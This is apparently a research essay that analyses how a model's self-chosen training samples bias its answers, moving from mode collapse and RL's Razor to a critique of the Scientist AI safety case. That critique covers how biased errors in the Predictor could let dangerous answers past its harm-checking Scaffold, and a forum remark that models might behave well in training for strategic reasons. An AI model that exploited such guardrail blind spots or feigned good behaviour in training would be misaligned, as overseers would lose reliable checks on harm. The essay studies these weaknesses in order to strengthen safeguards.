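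Calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, has a similar problem. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy distillation improved accuracy but left models severely overconfident. They trace the overconfidence to the extra information the teacher has during training. A teacher that has seen the solution can be sure of it, and the student copies that confidence without having seen the solution. Replacing the stated confidence with the student's measured success rate greatly improved calibration. The original target was wrong for a model that has to answer unaided, and a larger student would have copied it more closely.

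### Tuning towards a reward-weighted target

Developers also tune language models on a reward $R$, usually with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. With this penalty, the target is a fixed reference model's distribution weighted by $e^{R/\beta}$, and GFlowNet losses can train a model towards it directly. Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues introduced the idea in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2023), training language models to sample from posteriors, for instance over a missing sentence in a story. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) separates text generation from training so that the model can learn from older samples. *FlowRL* (2025) uses a learned partition function to match a reward distribution instead of maximizing the reward.

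Fawkes and Hartford tested their family of losses on language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, training them on solutions to mathematics problems that the models had generated 50 training steps earlier. Losses closer to forward KL gave more varied output, and losses at the other end of the family gave higher rewards. Nobody could compute the correct distribution over solutions, so the experiment can't show which solutions each loss favoured.

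A smaller experiment with images used a diffusion model of handwritten digits, tuned to produce only even digits, which should all have been equally common. The model tuned with trajectory balance produced too many 0s and 6s. Other losses from the same family gave more even samples when starting from the same pretrained model, so a network of that size could evidently do better.

### Where the collapse comes from

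GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target is often to blame. For two texts $y_1$ and $y_2$, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the target $G$, the relation is

$$\log\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two texts are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, $\beta$ determines how much more likely the higher-reward text should be. At $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, it should be about $10^{43}$ times as likely, so a perfect sampler would practically never produce the lower-reward text. More capacity or better exploration would only bring the model closer to this narrow target.

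With equal rewards, the last term is zero and the target keeps the reference model's ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer either "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually "1", which the original model preferred, but sometimes "2".

The target cannot explain the runs that settled on "2", because it never makes the less likely of two equally rewarded answers the more likely one. Capacity can't explain them either, because many runs of the same model came close to an even split when GX-Chen and colleagues changed the rewards so that the target gave both answers equal probability. The remaining explanation is the optimization, including the model's choice of its own samples.

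A rough calculation shows that the correction is weak. Suppose the original model answers "1" 70% of the time (an invented figure), and this has risen by chance to 99% during training. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the penalty favours "2" over "1" by only about 0.004, compared with a reward of 1 for any correct answer. The model also writes "2" only once in a hundred attempts, so training rarely applies even this small advantage. Random differences between batches can then decide the outcome. GX-Chen and colleagues did not vary the sampling seed separately, so this explanation is untested. The skewed target probably contributes too, since changing it to an even split helped so much.

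*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward objective itself and describes the KL penalty as only opposing it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome. A rare answer then counts more when it appears, which compensates for how seldom the model samples it.

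### RL's Razor

Training on self-chosen samples may also affect which of several equally good solutions a model learns. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers. They used a language model with 3 billion parameters on three tasks and a robot model on a fourth. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better, even without a KL penalty.

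They explain this by how far each method moves the model. In a small version of the experiment, a network had to label images of even digits with any even number and images of odd digits with any odd number, so many different distributions over labels get a perfect score. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, predicted almost all of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$). The relationship was weaker for the language models ($R^2=0.71$).

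For a simple class of models and rewards of 0 or 1, Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy gradients converge to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. Suppose a network is rewarded for giving an image of a 4 any even label, and it starts out answering "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and an odd number otherwise. The closest perfect solution removes the odd labels and keeps the 3 to 1 ratio of "4" to "2", so "4" rises to 75% and "2" to 25%. Always answering "2" would also get a perfect score but would be much further from the starting model.

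Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods to test whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model trains on its own samples. Two methods used the model's own answers and two used fixed ones, and one method in each pair also trained on incorrect answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers kept it closer to the original model. Song Lai and colleagues had also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they attributed this to learning from incorrect answers, an explanation this comparison contradicts.

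However, the effect did not require self-generated samples. In the digit task, supervised training on labels from the closest perfect solution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the answers of a model already trained with reinforcement learning did as well as that model. Once the target is fixed, it seems to matter little where the samples come from.

Piskorz and colleagues found similar results in distillation. Changing the source of the text while keeping the teacher fixed had little effect on forgetting, and the learning rate mattered far more. Average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. At matched rates in their arithmetic task, training on the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's own. This is a serious objection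 to the claim that self-generated samples are enough to protect earlier abilities. It doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns rewards that many solutions can satisfy, whereas a teacher specifies one solution.

The test with "1" and "2" is harder to reconcile with the theorem. The solution closest to the original model would keep its ratio between the two answers, but in nearly every run the model stopped producing one of them. The theorem describes idealized training, and real runs with limited batches can evidently end up further from the original model than necessary.

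For posterior sampling, RL's Razor is therefore mostly a reason to be careful about incomplete targets. The starting model and its samples can determine whatever the reward does not specify, even in a network of unlimited capacity. If the target fixes the probability of every outcome, there is only one optimal distribution, so the starting model and its samples can affect only which imperfect fit training produces or how the model behaves in regions that training never reaches.

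### Measurements still missing

No experiment here varies the student's size, the source of its samples and the divergence together. *Solving Without Stopping* covers three sizes but trains every student on its own text. Zucchet and Linderman changed the source of the text for one size of student, and Piskorz and colleagues did so for one size in each of two model families. Distillation would allow a much more direct test, because researchers can sample from both the teacher and the student and compare how often each gives each kind of answer. Most studies instead report accuracy or average entropy, and neither shows which answers the student produces too often.

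There is even less evidence from released models. Zucchet and Linderman found that in OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of openly released models, entropy closely matched the loss on the data each model had last trained on, as their relation for forward KL predicts. These models spread too much probability over unlikely text, but they had learned from fixed text, so the result is not evidence about self-chosen samples. Fawkes and Hartford note that the developers of Kimi K2, another released model, used a version of the squared log-ratio loss. Its reference was the model that had generated the samples. Because that model changes during training, the loss's pointwise targets were not fixed. None of these studies tests whether a deployed system's own choice of training samples has biased its answers.

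## What the safety case for a disinterested predictor requires of its training samples

Scientist AI would also train partly on its own samples. Its safety case allows for a finished network that doesn't match the correct posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training favours dangerous networks over harmless ones that fit equally well. Whether this is true depends partly on how the system chooses its training samples.

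### A fixed target and a bound on dangerous predictors

The central component is the Predictor, a network $Q$ that takes a condition $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns a probability $Q(y\mid x)$. Its target is the posterior $P_n(y\mid x)$, which follows from a broad prior and a fixed dataset of $n$ records. Most records state only that someone said something. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the record is that the website made this claim, and the shape of the Earth is a latent variable that the Predictor has to infer.

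The training loss must be zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor. No part of training, including the choice of which saved version of the network to keep, may reward, penalize or select a predictor because of the effects its answers would have. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Its loss rises if such a forecast differs from the posterior, but not if the effects are unwelcome.

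A program called the Scaffold filters the Predictor's answers. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harm specified by the designers, with and without the release of an answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of that harm too much. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a probability of 55%, but the system also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it.

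The same network supplies both the answers and the safety checks, so a network that underestimates harm can let dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it with these checks would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with never answering, by more than a set limit. They measure the increase with the correct posterior, since the predictor's own estimates may be wrong.

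They then sort all predictors into narrow bands according to their loss. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start, when the parameters are random. Let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the largest factor by which training multiplies this share within a band. If $\nu_t$ is the distribution of predictors after $t$ training steps, the main theorem states that

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} .$$

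If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This bound holds in every band, so it also holds for the average over bands.

The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small rests on coordination. Suppose a guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm to 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgments for each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, similarly argues that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of all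 predictors. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

### A symmetry between futures

The ban on rewarding consequences is a rule about how developers write the training code. Its mathematical counterpart, consequence-invariance, concerns relabellings of the future that leave the past alone and preserve all prior probabilities. Swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow is a simple case. For a relabelling $\sigma$, the mirror image $\sigma Q$ of a predictor answers each query as $Q$ would answer the relabelled query. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it equals its mirror image under every such relabelling:

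$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x).$$

The posterior always has this property because it depends only on the prior and the data. A relabelling changes neither, since the data are already in the past.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with an object that moves one step left or right along a line. Its chance of moving right equals the probability that the Predictor announces, as long as this is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range makes itself true, so accuracy alone does not stop the Predictor from steering the object. But if the Predictor is invariant to swapping left and right, its answers at position $z$ must satisfy

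$$Q(\text{right}\mid z)=1-Q(\text{right}\mid -z).$$

The symmetry prevents the Predictor from steering the object towards position 5 by announcing 70% at both −3 and 3, because 70% at −3 requires 30% at 3. The Predictor can still steer it towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

An imperfect network will rarely be this symmetric. Bengio and colleagues expect asymmetric errors during training and consider them almost certain at the start, so they require the symmetry of the training process instead:

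$$\Pr(Q\to Q')=\Pr(\sigma Q\to\sigma Q').$$

Here $\Pr(Q\to Q')$ is the probability that an update turns the predictor $Q$ into $Q'$. The update must turn the mirror image of $Q$ into the mirror image of $Q'$ with the same probability.

### Two kinds of feedback

The design excludes feedback from deployed answers to training. In the wet-grass example, such feedback would occur if the gardener read the Predictor's estimate and adjusted the sprinkler in response, and the result then affected the loss. A later training run may use records of what the gardener did, but only as ordinary observations in a new, fixed dataset.

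The design includes a different kind of feedback. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might explain an observation, such as "it rained" and "the sprinkler ran". The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system samples a truth value from that probability. The system may then condition the next query on that value, for instance how likely the sprinkler is to have run if it didn't rain. The latent statements also produce gradients that train the Predictor.

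The gardener never hears about these samples. But the Predictor's own probabilities affect how often each condition comes up in training, much as a GFlowNet's policy affects which states it visits. Bengio and colleagues do not commit to a single training algorithm, so the strength of this effect is an open question.

A similar choice arises when the system learns about the effects of its own answers. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, propose to ask during training how likely an event would be if the Predictor gave the answer $q$, for different values of $q$. They say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. If training used only values of $q$ near the Predictor's current answers, the Predictor would learn little about the effects of very different answers.

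### When the Predictor's samples set the weights

Bengio and colleagues do set conditions for the training queries. The loss must be an average over a query distribution $\pi$, with

$$\pi(x,y)=\pi(\sigma x,\sigma y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi(\text{safety queries})\ge\tau_s .$$

The first condition gives a query and its relabelled twin equal weight. The second reserves a minimum share $\tau_s$ for the queries the guardrail relies on.

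When the distribution of training queries follows the Predictor's own samples, an asymmetric error breaks the first condition. Suppose a fair coin will decide tomorrow which of two identical new pumps, A or B, cools a reactor. The Predictor samples a pump and then trains on queries about what happens if that pump runs. If it wrongly gives A a 60% probability, A gets 60% of these queries and B gets 40%. The pumps would get equal shares only if the Predictor gave each exactly 50%, and Bengio and colleagues do not expect such symmetry in training.

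Unequal weights matter even by LawZero's informal standard. Fornasiere and colleagues write that an ordinary classifier has no goal, but that one which "artificially places double the weight on one class does have a preference". If the Predictor samples one pump twice as often as the other, the average update is the same as if a developer had doubled that pump's weight, although nobody chose to do so.

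The training process as a whole can nevertheless keep its symmetry. This is an inference from the definitions, which Bengio and colleagues do not draw. Write $\pi_Q$ for the query distribution that $Q$ produces. If the sampling rule ignores labels, the mirror image of $Q$ produces the mirror image of its distribution:

$$\pi_{\sigma Q}(x,y)=\pi_Q(\sigma x,\sigma y).$$

Because the posterior is symmetric, a given error on a query increases the loss as much as the same error on its twin. A predictor and its mirror image therefore have the same loss on their own samples. If the network and the optimizer are also symmetric between the two sides, the predictor's updates mirror those of its mirror image. The process then meets the requirement for training even though the query distribution is lopsided at almost every step.

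A symmetric process can still produce biased predictors. For example, the toy sampler with one adjustable number ends up going right either 93% or 7% of the time, depending on its early draws. If half of all runs end on each side, the distribution over runs is symmetric, but a company deploys the network from a single run, and that network is biased.

Symmetry across runs does limit how often any one bias occurs. If the starting distribution is also symmetric, and relabelling can turn a dangerous set of predictors into $N$ non-overlapping versions of equal probability, each version has a probability of at most $1/N$. In another of the paper's examples, an object moves around a ring of $K$ positions from a random starting point. No position is special, so a process with this symmetry could produce predictors that steer towards a given position in at most one run in $K$. For the two pumps,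 the limit is as high as one half. Bengio and colleagues call the dependence on the number of versions a critical caveat and leave its analysis open.

### What could push many runs to the same side

The network's architecture can greatly weaken the protection that symmetry gives. Suppose a separate coin toss at each of ten plants chooses between pumps A and B. Relabelling any subset of the coins gives 1,024 possible patterns of bias. A network with one parameter shared across all ten plants can only be biased towards A at every plant or B at every plant, so a bias towards A everywhere may appear in half of all runs instead of one in 1,024. Because such a network cannot represent the patterns in which only some of the coins are relabelled, its training cannot fully satisfy the symmetry requirement.

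The calculation for the chatbot has the same problem. If one feature of the network controls all 10,000 safety judgments, and 1% of predictors have that feature wrong, the share of dangerous predictors is 1% instead of $10^{-20000}$. Capacity-limited networks have to reuse parameters, so their errors are especially likely to be correlated.

The initial parameters could also favour one side. Random parameters have no coherent goal, as Fornasiere and colleagues point out, but they may still treat "pump A" and "pump B" differently if the network represents the two names differently. Bengio and colleagues see an advantage in starting with all answers near 50%, because the Predictor must give harm a very low probability to miss a danger, and even 1% requires a logit of −4.6. They also rule out starting from a pretrained language model, except in experiments. Doing so would give all runs the same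 model's asymmetries.

Data can push every run in the same direction without violating the symmetry. The relabellings exchange only futures that have equal prior probability and the same past. The two pumps qualify, but a request from a chemistry student and one from a poisoner generally do not. For most safety queries, the symmetry therefore does not constrain the direction of the Predictor's errors.

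Suppose 1% of a set of similar requests are dangerous, with a 30% chance of causing harm, and the rest have a 0.1% chance. A network too small to tell them apart must give the same estimate for all of them. The estimate that minimizes squared error in logits is 0.11%. Every run would therefore underestimate the risk of the dangerous requests, because they are rare in the data.

Self-sampling can make the imbalance worse. Suppose the Explainer proposes the latent statement "the user is planning an attack", which should have a probability of 5%, but the Predictor gives it 0.5%. The sampled value is then "true" only a tenth as often as it should be. The Predictor therefore gets little training on what follows if the user is planning an attack, even though the guardrail depends on those predictions.

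### Errors that barely change the loss

If a query makes up a share $\pi$ of the training samples and the loss is the squared error in logits, an error of size $e$ adds $\pi e^2$ to the average. A predictor with a total loss of 0.01 can be wrong by at most 0.32 on a query that makes up 10% of the samples, but by up to 100 on one that makes up a millionth of them. An error of 5 is enough to lower the predicted chance of harm from 50% to 0.7%.

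This affects the count of dangerous predictors within a loss band. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues treat the errors as a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, roughly one for each query, of which $m$ matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, the harm-related part averages $m/d$ of the total squared error. The probability that it reaches a much larger share $v$ is at most

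$$\exp\!\left[-\frac d2\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d}+(1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right].$$

With 10,000 queries, 100 of them related to harm, the average share is 1%. The probability that it reaches 50% is below $10^{-3500}$.

This calculation requires all queries to have about equal weight. If the harm-related queries come up only a hundredth as often as the others, predictors with the same loss can have errors about ten times larger on those queries. The 100 harm-related queries then typically account for half of the total squared error, and about half of all predictors in the band exceed 50%. To be dangerous, a predictor would also have to underestimate the harm on all 100 queries. The probability of this is about $10^{-30}$ if the signs of the errors are independent, but could be as high as one half if a shared parameter determines all the signs.

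Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in general terms. They warn that their estimate fails if harm-related errors lie along "flat, high-volume directions", in which predictors can change a great deal without much effect on the loss. Conversely, the estimate is cautious if training penalizes the dangerous errors heavily. They do not link flat directions to self-chosen queries, but each query that the Predictor's own samples make rare becomes a flat direction. A Predictor that underestimates a danger may therefore weaken the training pressure to correct that underestimate.

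Limited capacity also reduces the number of dimensions, because a network's errors can vary independently in at most as many directions as it has parameters. Bengio and colleagues instead take $d$ to be roughly the number of possible queries, which is astronomically large. In their bound, this limit would appear either as a smaller effective dimension or as a larger correction for the starting distribution.

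### Choosing which inconsistencies to resolve

Bengio and colleagues describe training as the removal of inconsistencies between the Predictor's beliefs. A large system cannot check all its beliefs at once, so something has to decide which ones to compare. Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, make this decision an explicit part of the algorithm. (Oliver Richardson and Bengio are among the authors of both papers.)

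The method represents beliefs as a graph whose arrows carry conditional probabilities, which may contradict each other. Each step has three parts:

1. A procedure called Refocus sets an attention weight for each belief and decides how far each may change.
2. The algorithm finds the joint distribution that best fits the beliefs under these weights. The remaining misfit, a weighted sum of KL divergences, is the inconsistency.
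3. It changes the adjustable beliefs to reduce the inconsistency.

Attention plays the same role here as the share of training samples in the two-skies example. If one belief puts the chance of rain at 90% and another at 50%, equal attention again gives a compromise of 75%, with an inconsistency of 0.22. If the algorithm attends only to the first belief, the inconsistency is zero and nothing changes.

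Samiei and colleagues recover many known methods by choosing different Refocus procedures. If attention depends on how much more surprising a trajectory is under the forward policy than under the backward policy, and vice versa, the result is trajectory balance with each trajectory's loss divided by its length.

On four grid problems, the modified loss generally converged faster early in training, and on some of the harder ones it also gave a more accurate final distribution. All the models found every mode. A capacity-limited sampler would have to trade some errors against others, and the extra factor would shift some of the error to longer trajectories because it gives them less weight.

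They also compared ways of choosing attention on small random graphs with four to seven variables. Attending to every belief, to a random half, or to the beliefs around one variable reduced the inconsistency each time, but distorted the joint distribution by different amounts. Attending to the beliefs around one variable distorted it most, especially on the larger graphs. Attending to a random half caused less distortion overall, but more per unit of inconsistency removed.

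These experiments start from beliefs that contradict each other, so there is no correct distribution for any strategy to recover. They still show that the choice of what to compare affects the final beliefs, even when every step only removes inconsistency. Samiei and colleagues warn that fixing one inconsistency can create others that go unseen, and they do not establish when the algorithm converges. The developers of Scientist AI would therefore have to show both that training only removes inconsistencies and that the rule for choosing which ones to remove is neutral.

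### What the defence proves and what it assumes

A defender of the safety case can accept nearly all of this. Biased samples can make the Predictor wrong about pumps or attackers, but training still uses no information about what the released answers cause, so the bias depends on content and not on consequences. To cause serious harm, it would have to line up by accident with a long series of safety judgments.

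The first part of this defence is strong as long as the exclusion holds. With a fixed dataset and no signal from deployment, two worlds that differ only in how people will use the answers lead to the same training run. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant. But they argue only informally that rewarding consequences would break the symmetry of the objective, and they leave the exact relation between the ban and the symmetry to future work. Later datasets could also let deployment influence training again, if earlier predictions have changed which events people record. The safety case assumes that data collection is neutral and does not cover that possibility.

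The second part depends much more on assumptions. The theorem follows by simple algebra if training cannot enrich the dangerous set too much, but nobody has proved that $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small for a real network. Symmetric training is a reason to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$, because it can favour dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations with things like gradients or the curvature of the loss. The algebra doesn't use this symmetry. Under self-sampling, the Predictor's own probabilities also affect its updates through the query weights. Some of those probabilities are probabilities of harm, so an accidental correlation with danger seems more likely than when the queries are fixed.

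Under the theorem, a bias can also be dangerous without depending on consequences. For example, a predictor with no hidden goal might underestimate all rare dangers because its training seldom covers them. That predictor belongs to the dangerous set if its guarded deployment raises the risk enough.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler argument that does not depend on the limit on enrichment. With enough data and computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's. The safety of the posterior's guarded deployment has to be assumed separately, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk. The argument does not cover a capacity-limited network, which never gets arbitrarily close to the posterior.

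### Criticism of the proposal

Before the formal safety case appeared, a commenter on the forum LessWrong raised related doubts about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The commenter argued that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents, because a program that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone carries out the moves it rates highest. The commenter added that mismatches between a world model and reality could act like persistent goals, even without hidden goals or inaccurate predictions.

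Systematic errors from self-chosen samples could cause such mismatches. If a Predictor always underestimates one kind of danger, the decisions people base on it will consistently lean the same way. Unlike a goal, such an error would not adapt if people changed how they used the answers. Another participant defended the system on this basis, arguing that an oracle selects its answers by a criterion such as truth, which does not depend on what people will do with them. The same participant expected dangerous agents to be less likely the less training depends on outcomes, but accepted that one could still arise by accident.

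One commenter in the discussion, making a point about computation, remarked that probably nobody would think it safer to draw a network's parameters at random until the loss is low. Yet $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the share of dangerous predictors among those this procedure would find. Counting predictors can even suggest that dangerous ones are common, since many different goals could lead a model to behave well in training for strategic reasons, and such models might therefore be common among those with a low loss. The share depends on how much probability the starting distribution gives to each kind of network, which is hard to judge by intuition.

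*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different problem with the samples, arguing that a system cannot find the correct causal model from passive data unless it makes causal assumptions or takes actions of its own. A reply points out that useful assumptions are easy to find: causes generally precede effects, and people usually describe causes correctly. The safety case assumes that the data become informative enough about the true causal model. If they do not, better training queries will not help, because the posterior itself remains uncertain. The essay also warns that an honest answer to a question such as how to cure cancer might include building a dangerous agent. This could happen even if the Predictor had no bias, and the failure would lie with the guardrail or the people using the system.

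### Safeguards for the query distribution

The most direct safeguard is to fix the query distribution before training. The Predictor's errors then cannot change how much weight each query gets, and if the designers weight each query and its relabelled twin equally, the symmetry condition holds at every step. A capacity-limited network will still make errors, but their distribution will follow from a choice that people can inspect. Training will be less efficient, because a fixed list will miss many latent statements that matter. Bengio and colleagues introduced the Explainer because there are far too many such statements to consider them all.

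Developers could keep some of the efficiency by letting the Explainer choose the statements but training on both truth values of each one. In the reactor example, every query about pump A would come with the same query about pump B. This would stop the toy sampler from settling on one side. However, ten true-or-false statements have 1,024 combinations, so a large system could balance only some of them.

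A minimum weight for safety queries keeps them in training, but a small minimum may have little effect. The table gives the best single answer under two losses for the earlier network, which can't distinguish dangerous requests, with a 30% chance of harm, from others with a 0.1% chance.

| Share of dangerous requests in training | Squared error in logits | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.4% |
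| 10% | 0.18% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 15% |

Raising the share tenfold hardly changes the answer under the first loss but changes it much more under the second. In both cases, improving the estimates for dangerous requests causes false alarms for harmless ones. The condition in the safety case is also weaker than it appears from the table, because it sets a minimum only for safety queries as a whole, and harmless requests could take up nearly all of that share. A useful minimum would have to apply to each kind of danger separately.

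A separately trained proposer could look for queries that the Predictor gets wrong, as the adaptive teacher for GFlowNets does. Rewarding the proposer for queries on which the Predictor has a high loss directs training towards neglected errors, whereas rewarding it for a low loss lets it succeed by avoiding difficult queries. A sensible test is whether training on its proposals reduces the Predictor's loss on a fixed set of queries that the proposer cannot influence.

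Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the component that generates hypotheses needs less scrutiny than the one that estimates probabilities, because a neutral estimator can reject misleading arguments. That is reasonable if the system is finished and its estimator is accurate. But during training, the generator helps decide which of the estimator's errors get corrected, so an untrustworthy generator can make the estimator less reliable.

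Audits on fixed queries can reveal bias, though they do not prevent it. For small problems, researchers can compute the exact posterior and record the signed error of each run. Where they know a symmetry, they don't need the posterior, because if the Predictor gives different answers to a query and its relabelled version, at least one answer is wrong. This test misses errors that affect both answers equally, and it does not apply to dangers that have no symmetric counterpart. Researchers must also keep the audit queries out of training, or good results on them will be weak evidence about other queries.

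Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks independently and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. They also propose testing whether gradients, curvature or other information available to the optimizer can predict which networks are dangerous. Researchers could test for bias from self-chosen samples by running both checks with fixed and with self-chosen queries, on networks of several sizes. Finding many dangerous networks in one loss band would refute the claim that they are rare. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, because even if 100 independent runs produced no dangerous networks, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.
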